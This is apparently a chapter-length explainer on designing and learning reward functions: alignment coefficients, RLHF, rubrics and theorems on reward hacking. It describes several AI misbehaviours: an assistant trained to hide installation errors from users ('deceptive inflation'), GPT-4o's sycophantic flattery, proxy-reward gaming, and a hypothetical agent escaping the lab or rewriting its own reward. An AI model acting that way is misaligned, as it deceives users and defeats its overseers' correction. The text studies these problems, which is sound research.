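It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. Here are four trips that start four squares from the goal, with their returns under three of the grid rewards:

| Trip | Steps | −1 per step | +1 towards the goal, otherwise 0 | 0 towards the goal, otherwise −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight there | 4 | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| One bump into a wall | 5 | −5 | 4 | −1 |
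| One step the wrong way | 6 | −6 | 5 | −1 |
| Three steps the wrong way | 10 | −10 | 7 | −3 |
| **Coefficient** | | **1** | **−0.91** | **0.91** |

The designer prefers shorter trips, so she ranks the four from top to bottom, which gives six pairs. The second reward ties the first two trips and reverses the other five pairs. Its coefficient is

$$\frac{0 - 5}{\sqrt{(5 + 1) \times 5}} \approx -0.91.$$

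The third reward ties the middle two trips and gets the other five pairs right, so its coefficient is 0.91.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners in the Hungry Thirsty environment. Participants repeatedly chose between two rewards to suit a domain expert, and they could see the expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. When they saw only the rewards and the ranking, they chose the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw each reward's coefficient, and to 95% when a chart showed where the rankings differed. They also found the choice easier with the coefficient.

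The researchers had no real expert, so they ranked the trajectories by the number of steps without hunger, and the ranking contained none of the doubts or inconsistencies of a human one. Participants also chose between ready-made rewards instead of writing their own, and their reported times didn't include producing a ranking. Three of the 11 participants made every choice correctly without the coefficient.

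In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people adjusted the rewards themselves. Some participants could see the coefficient, and agents trained on their rewards reached a landing pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Participants who could see the coefficient also reported a lower workload.

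### What a finite set of comparisons misses

A perfect coefficient means only that the reward ranks the chosen trajectories correctly. If the designer swaps the grid's one-bump trip for an eight-step trip with two steps the wrong way, the third reward now scores a perfect 1, because its returns are 0, −1, −2 and −3. But it still ranks the eight-step trip above the faster one with three bumps, the error that led Knox to class the reward as misaligned. The designer won't discover this unless she includes a trip with several bumps.

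Rare risks are even easier to miss. If the comparisons include no crash risk smaller than 10%, a crash reward of −100 can score as well as one of −10 million. But with −100, any crash risk below one in eleven is acceptable, while with −10 million, only risks below about one in a million are. The coefficient also gives every pair equal weight, regardless of the stakes.

Comparing more trajectories helps only if they are varied enough. In Hungry Thirsty, Muslimani and colleagues computed coefficients for 54 rewards using samples of different sizes. Coefficients from 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200, and the average rose to 0.98 with 100 trajectories. They chose trajectories from agents at several skill levels, but all in one layout of a tiny world. A car on public roads can get into far more kinds of situations, and training may lead it into some that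 nobody thought to include in the sample.

### Rewards written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have used language models for much of the trial and error. In Eureka (2023), a language model writes a reward function, the system trains an agent on it, and the model revises the function based on the results. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this approach with methods in which the model only fills in the numbers in a template. Text2Reward (2023) produced readable reward code that gave the agent frequent feedback.

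Newer systems search for rewards more systematically. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges successive versions of a reward in a tree and uses earlier attempts to decide what to try next. It reports good results on a range of low-level control tasks, but it still has to train agents repeatedly to find out which rewards work, which is slow and expensive. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards* argues that Eureka wastes some attempts because it has no way to handle uncertainty about particular parts of a reward.

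Automation doesn't remove the risk of overfitting. A system that tries many rewards with one learning algorithm may well pick a reward that works only with that algorithm, as many participants in Booth and colleagues' study did. The researchers note that automated methods usually fix the reward first and then tune everything else, and suggest that tuning them together may be better.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient could reduce the amount of training needed by rejecting bad reward functions before any agent is trained on them. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested this on 400 comparisons of racing behaviour. The coefficient reliably predicted which rewards would produce the preferred agents only when it used enough of the comparisons. The paper's main experiments had collected 10 comparisons per round for at most four rounds, so the coefficient probably did little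 to filter out bad rewards there.

All these systems also need a way to decide which of the trained agents is best. In Hungry Thirsty, a program can count the steps without hunger. That count already measures what the designer wants, so a language model can only add hints that help the agent learn faster. Nobody has such a formula for a task like driving considerately, so someone has to watch the agents and judge which did better.

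## Learning the reward from human judgements

Researchers can also use judgements about which agent drove better to create the reward function. In reward learning, people compare examples of behaviour, a program fits a reward function to their answers, and the agent trains on the fitted function, called a reward model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

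People can often recognise what they want without being able to write it down. When a system learns the reward from human comparisons, the designer doesn't have to choose the penalty for a crash, as long as the comparisons contain enough information to work it out.

### Turning comparisons into numbers

The fit uses the standard formula that failed on the circular votes of Ann, Ben and Cal. A reward model r predicts that a person will prefer example A to example B with probability

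$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}.$$

The probability is 50% when the scores are equal and rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

Suppose 100 people compare videos of a robot arm pouring tea. In video A it pours neatly, in B it fills the cup a little too full, and in C it splashes the saucer. If 73 people prefer A to B and 88 prefer B to C, running the formula backwards gives

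$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{73}{27} \approx 1, \qquad r(B) - r(C) = \ln\frac{88}{12} \approx 2.$$

Only the differences between rewards matter, so we can set r(C) to 0, which makes r(B) = 2 and r(A) = 3. The model then predicts that about 95% of people would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them. The rewards also rank gambles. A policy that always pours as in B earns 2, while one that pours as in A half the time and as in C the other half averages 1.5, so training would favour the first. This ranking comes from how often the 100 people agreed about the videos, since nobody asked them about the gamble.

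In practice r is a neural network, so it can score examples that nobody has judged. Each judgement raises the chosen example's score relative to the other's, in proportion to the probability that the model had given to the opposite judgement. When A's score is 1 higher than B's, a vote for A widens the gap with a strength of 0.27 and a vote for B narrows it with a strength of 0.73. If A gets 73 of 100 votes and B gets 27, the gap stays at 1 because 73 × 0.27 equals 27 × 0.73.

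### A backflip from 900 comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that modern neural networks could learn a reward from human judgements. Raters watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one they preferred, called them equally good or said that they couldn't compare them. The reward model scored each step, and a clip's score was the sum over its steps. The agent trained on the model's scores while raters made new comparisons. The system discarded the "can't compare" answers, so the reward didn't reflect which clips a person had been unable to compare.

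The best-known result is a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Training it took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, and it isn't clear how anyone would have written a reward for the backflip by hand. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, so the backflip matched what the system's builders wanted.

For most of the standard tasks, the judging was done by contractors who knew nothing about the method and had read only a one- or two-sentence description of the task. In eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed in seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat an agent trained on the real score because raters gave it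 credit for any progress towards passing other cars.

A Markov reward, which scores one step at a time, suits Hopper's single backflip but not a double backflip, for which the reward has to depend on how many times the robot has already turned. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that a reward model that takes history into account taught Hopper the double backflip from 300 comparisons, while a Markov reward failed. Learning a reward from people doesn't remove the limits on what a Markov reward can express.

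### InstructGPT and its labellers

OpenAI applied the method to language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Its GPT-3 model had learned to continue text, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. OpenAI trained it first on answers that people wrote, then to score well on a reward model fitted to people's rankings, and called the result InstructGPT. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so the rankings gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

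Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of an equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They preferred InstructGPT's answers even when it was less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

Those percentages came mostly from contractors. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) describes 40 labellers, hired through Upwork and Scale AI, whom OpenAI trained and gave detailed instructions. Customers wrote many of the prompts but didn't rank the answers. The results therefore measure how well the answers suited the labellers' reading of OpenAI's instructions. They are good evidence that a reward model can improve answers to everyday requests, but weak evidence about what millions of users want.

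### Written principles and rubrics

By 2026, human comparisons were only one source of a language model's reward. Programs checked answers in mathematics and coding, and written standards covered much of the rest.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in December 2022, was an early method of the second kind. People write a list of principles, a language model uses them to decide which of two answers is less harmful, and the developers fit a reward model to its choices. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a combination of rewards based on whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

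A rubric breaks the standard for a good answer into separate items, each worth points. Another language model marks each answer against these items, and the total points become the reward. In 2025, researchers at Scale AI used rubrics this way to train models on medical and scientific questions, which often have no single answer that a program could check.

Rubrics make the standard explicit, so experts can argue about each line, but someone still has to set the points by hand. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and 3 points each for asking how long the pain has lasted, listing possible causes, mentioning risk factors and being polite. An answer that does the other four but omits the ambulance gets 12 points, and one that contains only "call an ambulance now" gets 10. The rubric's writer can raise the 10 to 20, but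 she is then choosing a trade-off herself, as she would with a crash penalty.

### When comparisons are enough

Under ideal conditions, people's comparisons provide enough information to find the best policy. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) restate a result by Skalse and colleagues that applies when people see complete trajectories and their answers follow the fitting formula exactly. With unlimited answers, the formula gives the gap in return between any two trajectories, as it did for the tea. These gaps determine all the returns, except for a constant added to every one. The reward for individual steps may still be ambiguous, but the best policy depends only on the returns.

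Under the formula, people make fewer errors when the gap between two trajectories is larger, so their error rate measures the gap. Error-free comparisons lack this information, which is why, as noted earlier, they show only which trajectory is better.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of why those errors matter. An agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is the better choice if the prize is worth 11, since it averages 0.5, but the worse one if the prize is worth 9, since it averages −0.5. Someone who never errs ranks the prize first, the safe option second and the loss last in both cases, so the agent can't learn from her answers whether to gamble.

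If people err as the formula predicts, they would choose the safe option over the prize about 17 times in a million when the prize is worth 11, and about 123 times in a million when it is worth 9. Detecting that difference would take tens of thousands of comparisons, and it would work only if people never made mistakes for any other reason. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the answer. That would add about 50,000 wrong answers per million in both cases, which would hide the difference.

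A crash penalty is just as hard to learn from comparisons of single drives, because the few answers that favour a crash over staying parked will be careless mistakes, which don't show how bad people think a crash is. To find the right penalty, a designer has to ask people about gambles, such as whether they would accept a small chance of a crash in order to make the trip.

### People judge by prospects

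The formula for fitting a reward to people's judgements of clips assumes that they add up the rewards within each clip. Knox and colleagues imagine a clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall. In another clip, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum because it contains no damage, but most people would prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. When chance plays no part,

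$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - [R + V(\text{end})],$$

where R is the sum of rewards in the clip and V is the best return available from a state. In the grid with a reward of −1 per step, consider two clips that start four squares from the goal. In one the robot takes two steps towards it, and in the other two steps away. Both have a sum of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 and the second has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. Putting regrets into the formula in place of sums, the model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first.

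Comparing the summed rewards of two equally long clips also cannot reveal a constant added to every step. The extra 2 per step that made the robot in the grid avoid the goal, for example, raises both sums by the same amount. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every run the same length, though their stated reason was that the end of a run gives the agent a clue about the task.

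Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always determine which policies are best, even if people never err. They also collected judgements from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers about a delivery agent on a small map. Regret predicted these judgements better than sums of reward did, and the rewards learned with it led to policies that better matched people's preferences.

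The weakness of regret is that the rater has to know the best behaviour. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024), a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. She wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, so she prefers a clip in which it moves left. A learning algorithm that models the grid correctly, and assumes that her beliefs about it are correct too, will infer that she values the left edge for its own sake.

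Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by R + V(end), where V is the person's own estimate, right or wrong, of what will follow. The program fits r and V together, so her mistake about the grid goes into V and her wish for the treasure stays in r. In the same way, it could learn that a chess player who likes clips of captured queens only wants to win. They prove that the fitted r ranks lotteries as the person does if two axioms hold. One is that some reward expresses her preferences. The other requires, among other things, that she expects any clip's effects on the future to fade eventually, which is more plausible for a treasure hunt than for a fatal crash, whose effects are permanent.

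There is reason to think that people look ahead, since the Enduro raters rewarded progress towards passing other cars. Marklund and Van Roy cite weaker evidence, a finding by Christiano and colleagues that learned rewards gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before a reward. In those runs a program supplied the answers, using only the true rewards within each clip, so the finding can't show how people judge.

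### Evaluators who miss things

Raters can also reward only what they see. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6 to the user, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6, because it is harder to fix. When the screen is blank, the user thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant left the computer alone (worth 0) and a 20% chance of a hidden failure, so she rates the blank screen at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2.

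If half of all installations succeed, the two possible policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Value as it appears to the user | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hide errors | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 2.4 | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 0 |

A reward model fitted to her answers learns the middle column, so training produces an assistant that hides errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which an agent does worse work to make a better impression, for example by filling the screen with logs the user doesn't want to read. They prove that when a given state always looks the same to the evaluator, a policy that gets the best possible ratings from her but isn't actually the best must show at least one of these faults.

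A designer who knows what the evaluator believes can sometimes correct for the evaluator's mistakes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses a well-known case in which raters watched a simulated robot hand try to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes hovered between the camera and the ball, and raters who mistook this for a grasp approved. If the designer knows what they thought they saw, she can credit their approval to grasping rather than hovering.

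This works only if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough. If she always believes that a robot that grasps the ball also holds it gently, we can't tell from her ratings how much she values each. Lang and Forré formalize this condition and suggest using large AI models to estimate what evaluators believe, but their paper is theoretical.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that people comparing two answers may split evenly because the answers are equally good, or because the difference takes effort to notice even when it is in plain view. The standard formula treats both cases as a small gap in reward.

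Suppose A is the best of three answers to a tax question, B is second and C is worst. B and C use the same method, so C's mistake is easy to see next to B, and 75% of raters prefer B to C. A uses a different method, so it is harder to see that A is better. Only 52% prefer A to B, and 55% prefer A to C. The majority is right about every pair, but if each pair is compared equally often, the fitted reward ranks answers by their average share of wins. That share is 61.5% for B and 53.5% for A, so B comes first, and more raters of the same kind wouldn't change that.

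Xing also analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different language models. The votes contained more circularity than chance would explain, and no scalar reward can fit the circular part. Uneven attention could cause this, but so could ordinary disagreement among voters.

Better questions help when people are inattentive. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), someone demonstrates how a robot should carry coffee but pays little attention to how close it gets to other people. The robot detects that she was inconsistent about this distance, asks her to compare two movements that differ mainly in it, and explains what to look at. In simulation, targeting the questions this way improved on a standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a user study, the targeted questions and the explanations each helped. But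 the robot chooses from a supplied list of features, so it can't ask about a concern that isn't on the list.

### Errors or preferences?

All these repairs rely on an assumption about how people go wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, shows that a program can't learn people's errors and preferences together just by watching what they do.

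A chess player who loses her queen may want to win and have made a mistake. She may also have wanted to lose the queen and played perfectly, or have wanted to keep it but always do the opposite of what would serve her. Each explanation combines a goal with a way of pursuing it, and all three predict the same move. They also predict the same behavior in everything else she does, so further observation doesn't show which one is right.

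Preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, doesn't help a program work out what a person wants. The true explanation of her behaviour is long because it has to describe both her goals and her particular weaknesses. The false explanation that she wants to do exactly what she does, and does it perfectly, takes only a line more than a description of her behaviour.

Answers to comparison questions are behaviour too, so asking people doesn't avoid the problem of telling their preferences from their mistakes. The formula used to fit the reward model assumes that people choose the better option more often than not and that their errors are random. This is reasonable for pouring tea, but it fails when most people make the same mistake, such as missing a subtle falsehood in a fluent answer. The reward model then learns the mistake as if it were a preference.

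People infer each other's goals all the time despite the theorem, because they already share many assumptions about which actions are mistakes. A designer has to supply such assumptions herself, and the data can't confirm all of them.

### When users approved of flattery

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. The model became noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as endorsing harmful statements. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

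The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press after an answer. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. An invented example shows how a new signal can do this without anyone changing the old one. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and gets a thumbs-up 60% of the time, while a flattering reply scores 5 and gets one 90% of the time. If a thumbs-up is worth w points, the totals are

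$$8 + 0.6w \quad \text{and} \quad 5 + 0.9w.$$

The honest reply scores higher overall as long as w is below 10. Above that, the flattering one does, although the honest reply still scores higher on the main signal by the same margin.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were not the only possible cause, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Like the ratings, the tests before the launch missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users' reactions were positive.

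Users had therefore approved of the new model, at least in the moment. A thumbs-up records how someone feels on reading a reply, before they have acted on the advice and found out whether it was good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead.

### Rewards from measured outcomes

In April 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed basing rewards mainly on what happens in the world. For example, someone who eats a cake can judge its recipe better than a cook who has only read it. They argued that an agent that learns only from experts' advance judgements can't discover ideas that the experts underrate.

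Measurements alone don't show what a particular user wants, so Silver and Sutton proposed using people's feedback differently, to choose and combine the measurements. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) describes an agent that adjusts its reward function as the user's goals change, adding new metrics and dropping ones that no longer matter.

Suppose a fitness coach starts with a reward of 1 for each kilometre the user runs in a day. It recommends a plan with 10 kilometres and six hours of sleep over one with 6 kilometres and eight hours of sleep. The user tells it that she is exhausted, and it adds a reward of 3 for each hour of sleep. The plans now score 10 + 18 = 28 and 6 + 24 = 30, so the coach changes its advice. She didn't have to name a number, only to complain about a result she had experienced. Silver and Sutton suggested that people could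 correct a bad reward this way before it did serious harm, though they didn't claim that this guarantees a good outcome.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that feedback can only select from the rewards available. If a reward function has 100 adjustable settings and every combination would make a very capable agent dangerous, adjusting them cleverly doesn't help. He thinks this is the case, because nearly all the rewards that researchers have proposed depend only on outward behaviour and its results. Such a reward scores not lying the same as lying without being caught. A capable agent could also raise the user's ratings by manipulating her, as the video app did by changing her tastes.

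Silver and Sutton's best answer is that people will notice bad behaviour and change the reward. Byrnes accepts this for obvious faults such as flagrant lying and cheating, which he expects developers to remove by ordinary debugging. His objection concerns future systems in which reinforcement learning plays a much larger part. If such a system planned to copy itself out of the laboratory or rewrite its own reward, changing the reward afterwards would be too late.

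Byrnes also agrees that even a good reward function may have settings that can only be found by trial and error. He thinks researchers still lack a family of reward functions that includes some safe ones. He looks to human social instincts for ideas, though he doesn't claim to have a complete design. A person can feel proud or ashamed when nobody is watching, just by imagining what a friend would think. A comparable reward for an AI system would depend on its thoughts as well as its actions, so designers would need a reliable way to read those thoughts.

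Silver and Sutton's method seems well suited to the fitness coach, because the user feels the results herself and can delete the app. It is much harder to rely on when the agent could mislead its users or stop them from changing its reward.

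## Whether a nearly correct reward is good enough

The fitness coach started with a poor reward, which its user corrected after one exhausting plan. Until somebody makes such a correction, an agent maximises a proxy that is only roughly right. The claim's fourth premise is that this does little harm. Researchers have proved several theorems about when the premise holds. Most are discouraging, though some are weaker than their papers' titles suggest.

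### Proxies that never reverse a ranking

The first formal definition of reward hacking comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Write J for a policy's expected return. A proxy is hackable if, for some pair of policies π and π′,

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

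A proxy reward is hackable if an agent can raise its score by switching to a policy that serves the person less well. If no pair of policies allows this, the proxy is unhackable, although it may still give the same score to two policies that have different true rewards.

In one example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and it gets a fixed reward for each room it cleans. The table lists the rewards in that order.

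| True reward | Proxy | Pair that the proxy reverses |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | Attic alone ranks above bedroom and kitchen |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | None |
| (1, 1.5, 2) | (1, 1, 1) | None |
| (1, 1.5, 3) | (1, 1, 1) | Attic and bedroom rank above kitchen alone |

When the three rooms matter equally, a proxy of (1, 0, 0) gives 1 for the attic and 0 for each of the other rooms, so it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two. A proxy of (1, 1, 0) never ranks one clean room above two, because any two rooms get at least 1 and a single room gets at most 1. But small changes to the true reward can matter. Raising the kitchen's true value from 2 to 3 makes the proxy in the last two rows hackable.

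The two safe rows assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also choose at random, one policy could clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The (1, 1, 0) proxy scores the first policy higher, 1 to 0.9, but the second cleans more rooms on average, 1.9 to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only in two uninteresting cases. Either the proxy or the true reward is trivial, giving every policy the same value, or the two rewards are equivalent, ranking all policies identically.

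The proof is short if a policy may toss a coin at the start and stick with the result. If two rewards have no reversals, meaning they never rank two policies in opposite orders, they must share a best policy and a worst policy. An agent can mix these by following the best one with some probability and the worst one otherwise. Under each reward, every other policy is as good as some mixture. Suppose a policy is as good as the mixture with a 60% chance of the best policy under the true reward, but only as good as the 40% mixture under the proxy. The 50% mixture is then worse than that policy under the true reward and better under the proxy, which is a reversal. To avoid all reversals, each policy must match the same mixture under both rewards, so both rank all policies the same way. The theorem also covers policies that make a new random choice at each step, and it still holds if the agent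 considers only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

For a finite list of policies, however, such as all the deterministic ones in a small environment, Skalse and colleagues conclude that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that this theorem needs, which is that the visit counts of the listed policies must not all lie on one line. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. The condition fails, for example, when a robot has one state and two buttons, and the listed policies press the left button always, half the time or never. A reward that favours the left button ranks these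 three policies in one order, a reward that favours the right button reverses the order, and any other reward ties all three, so a proxy cannot be partly right. The paper calls the theorem's omission of this condition a minor oversight, and designers can easily meet the condition in practice.

Nearly every proxy is hackable, but the resulting errors can be small. In the house with three equally important rooms, a proxy that values the attic and bedroom at 1 each and the kitchen at 1.01 is hackable. It ranks cleaning only the kitchen (1.01) above always cleaning the attic and cleaning the bedroom one time in 200 (1.005). The policy it favors cleans only 0.005 fewer rooms on average, and the best policy under the proxy is still to clean the whole house. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict, because it also counts pairs in which a policy with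 a low proxy score happens to do something wonderful. They give the example of an agent solving climate change while learning to wash dishes, which they consider very unlikely.

### When goals compete for resources

The cleaning robot can clean every room because cleaning one takes nothing away from another. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study worlds where the several attributes a person cares about do compete. More of each attribute is better, but a constraint limits which combinations are possible. A robot gradually changes the world to increase a proxy that omits at least one of these attributes.

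Suppose the owner of a video site cares about revenue and about users' well-being. A unit of revenue is worth 4 and a unit of well-being is worth 1, but the proxy reward includes only revenue. The site starts with no revenue and 9 units of well-being. Gaining the first unit of revenue lowers well-being by 1 unit, and each further unit lowers it by twice as much as the one before.

| Revenue (the proxy) | Well-being | True value |
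|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 6 | 14 |
| 3 | 2 | 14 |
| 4 | −6 | 10 |
| 5 | −22 | −2 |
| 10 | −1,014 | −974 |

At first the proxy works well. The easy revenue does users little harm, and somebody who checked the site after two units would conclude that the reward was good. Later, each additional unit of revenue the robot earns reduces users' well-being by more than the last.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If any well-being were left, the robot could still trade it for revenue. They also prove that the damage has no limit under certain conditions. If, for every level of true value, the possible states that reach it form a bounded region, then optimising any proxy with a missing attribute eventually takes the true value below any given level, provided that the missing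 attribute can fall far enough.

Both conditions matter. If each unit of revenue always lowered well-being by just 1 unit, it would add 4 − 1 = 3 to the true value, and the proxy would work for ever. If well-being couldn't fall below 0, the robot would have to stop at a revenue of about 3.3. The true value would then be 13.3, less than the best possible but well above the 9 the site started with. The theorem therefore fits cases where trade-offs get steadily worse and the neglected attribute can fall a long way. People's health and trust plausibly meet both conditions, but the tidiness of a warehouse probably doesn't.

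*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports that the philosopher Sven Neth found the work insightful but criticised this model's choice of proxies. He pointed out that a proxy can also take account of every attribute but combine them more crudely than the person does. Neth has doubts about proxies in general too, and his *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) discusses when maximising one is harmful and suggests that this is a problem for applying decision theory.

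Cross and colleagues take up his suggestion using the example of a restaurant. The owner cares about meals served and customer satisfaction, and the agent is rewarded for both but may trade them off at a different rate. They prove that for any efficient combination of the two, meaning one where neither can rise without the other falling, some proxy that rewards both will lead the agent there. Under one such proxy, the agent gives up satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

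But that proxy has to be badly wrong. Suppose the possible combinations satisfy m² + s² ≤ 100, where m measures meals and s satisfaction, and the owner values m + s. The best choice is about 7.1 of each, for a total of 14.1. A proxy that gives meals twice the proper weight leads to 8.9 and 4.5, for a total of 13.4, so the owner loses only 5%. With ten times the proper weight, the loss is 23%. When the limits curve like this, getting the weights roughly right is enough for most purposes.

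### One overrated state

Cross and colleagues report a more alarming result about a proxy that is exactly right almost everywhere. An agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People want both trains to go straight. Turning one train causes a delay, and turning both causes a crash.

| Trains | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
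| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent's values match people's in three states out of four, but an agent that maximises them will still crash the trains. Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if ever more powerful optimisation of it always leads to the state that people value least. If people regard no state as perfect, such a proxy exists whenever the designers' checks allow it to be wrong about even one state. Ten switches have 1,024 configurations, so an agent guaranteed to be right about 99.9% of them could still be wrong about one and cause a crash.

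The guarantee can be looser if people regard some states as perfect, because a catastrophic proxy must then undervalue all of those states too. But this is partly due to how "catastrophic" is defined. If going straight were worth 1.0 to both people and the agent, the agent would be indifferent between going straight and crashing. Its values would no longer count as catastrophic, because some optimisers would choose to go straight, but it would still be unsafe to let the agent run a railway.

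A similar result holds when states vary continuously, such as the positions of objects in a room. Suppose the designers test the proxy on randomly sampled states and require it to be nearly always close to the human value. However strict the test is, a proxy can pass it and still have a thin spike of high value at the worst state. The thinner the spike, the less likely random tests are to land on it. An agent looking for the highest proxy value will still seek out that state.

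Compare this with a reward that is slightly wrong at every step and never very wrong at any. Suppose the proxy is always within 0.01 of the true reward and the discount factor is 0.99. For any policy, the two returns can differ by at most

$$0.01 \times (1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.01}{1 - 0.99} = 1.$$

At worst, the proxy reward overstates the return of the policy the agent picks by 1 and understates the return of the best policy by 1, so the person loses at most 2 in return. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the highest possible return is 100, so a loss of 2 is tolerable.

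A nearly correct reward is good enough if it is close to the true reward in every state the agent can reach. Testing a sample of states can only establish that it is close in most states.

### What evaluators leave out

Two other papers from 2026 argue that serious errors are hard to avoid. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that because an evaluation covers only some of the qualities of good work, an agent with limited effort will put too little into the rest. In the 1990s, economists proved similar results about employees.

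For example, suppose an agent has 100 hours to divide between making a program fast and making it readable. Both matter equally, and the quality of each is the square root of the hours spent on it. An even split gives a total quality of 7.07 + 7.07 = 14.1. Suppose the evaluation measures only speed, so the agent acts as though speed matters twice as much as readability. It spends 80 hours on speed and 20 on readability, for a total of 8.9 + 4.5 = 13.4.

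This is reward hacking as Wang and Huang define it, and they call it inevitable. But their theorem proves only that the result falls short of the best possible, in this example by 5%. The program may still be much better than it was before the agent started. The theorem also depends on the model's assumption that some qualities have no effect on the score at all. Finite evaluation is not enough to produce the result, because even a single score could add up every quality with the right weights, and an agent maximising that score would divide its effort perfectly.

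Their second theorem is about agents with many tools. Using each tool properly is one quality, and using each pair of tools together properly can be another. If every pair matters, there are 10 + 45 = 55 qualities with ten tools and 100 + 4,950 = 5,050 with 100. A team that can check five qualities per tool covers 91% of them with ten tools and 10% with 100. This assumes that each quality needs its own check, but a single test of whether the finished program works would cover many combinations at once, though like any test it could miss things.

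In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. They argue that nearly all such rewards lead a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe unless the designer supplies far more information about her preferences than is practical.

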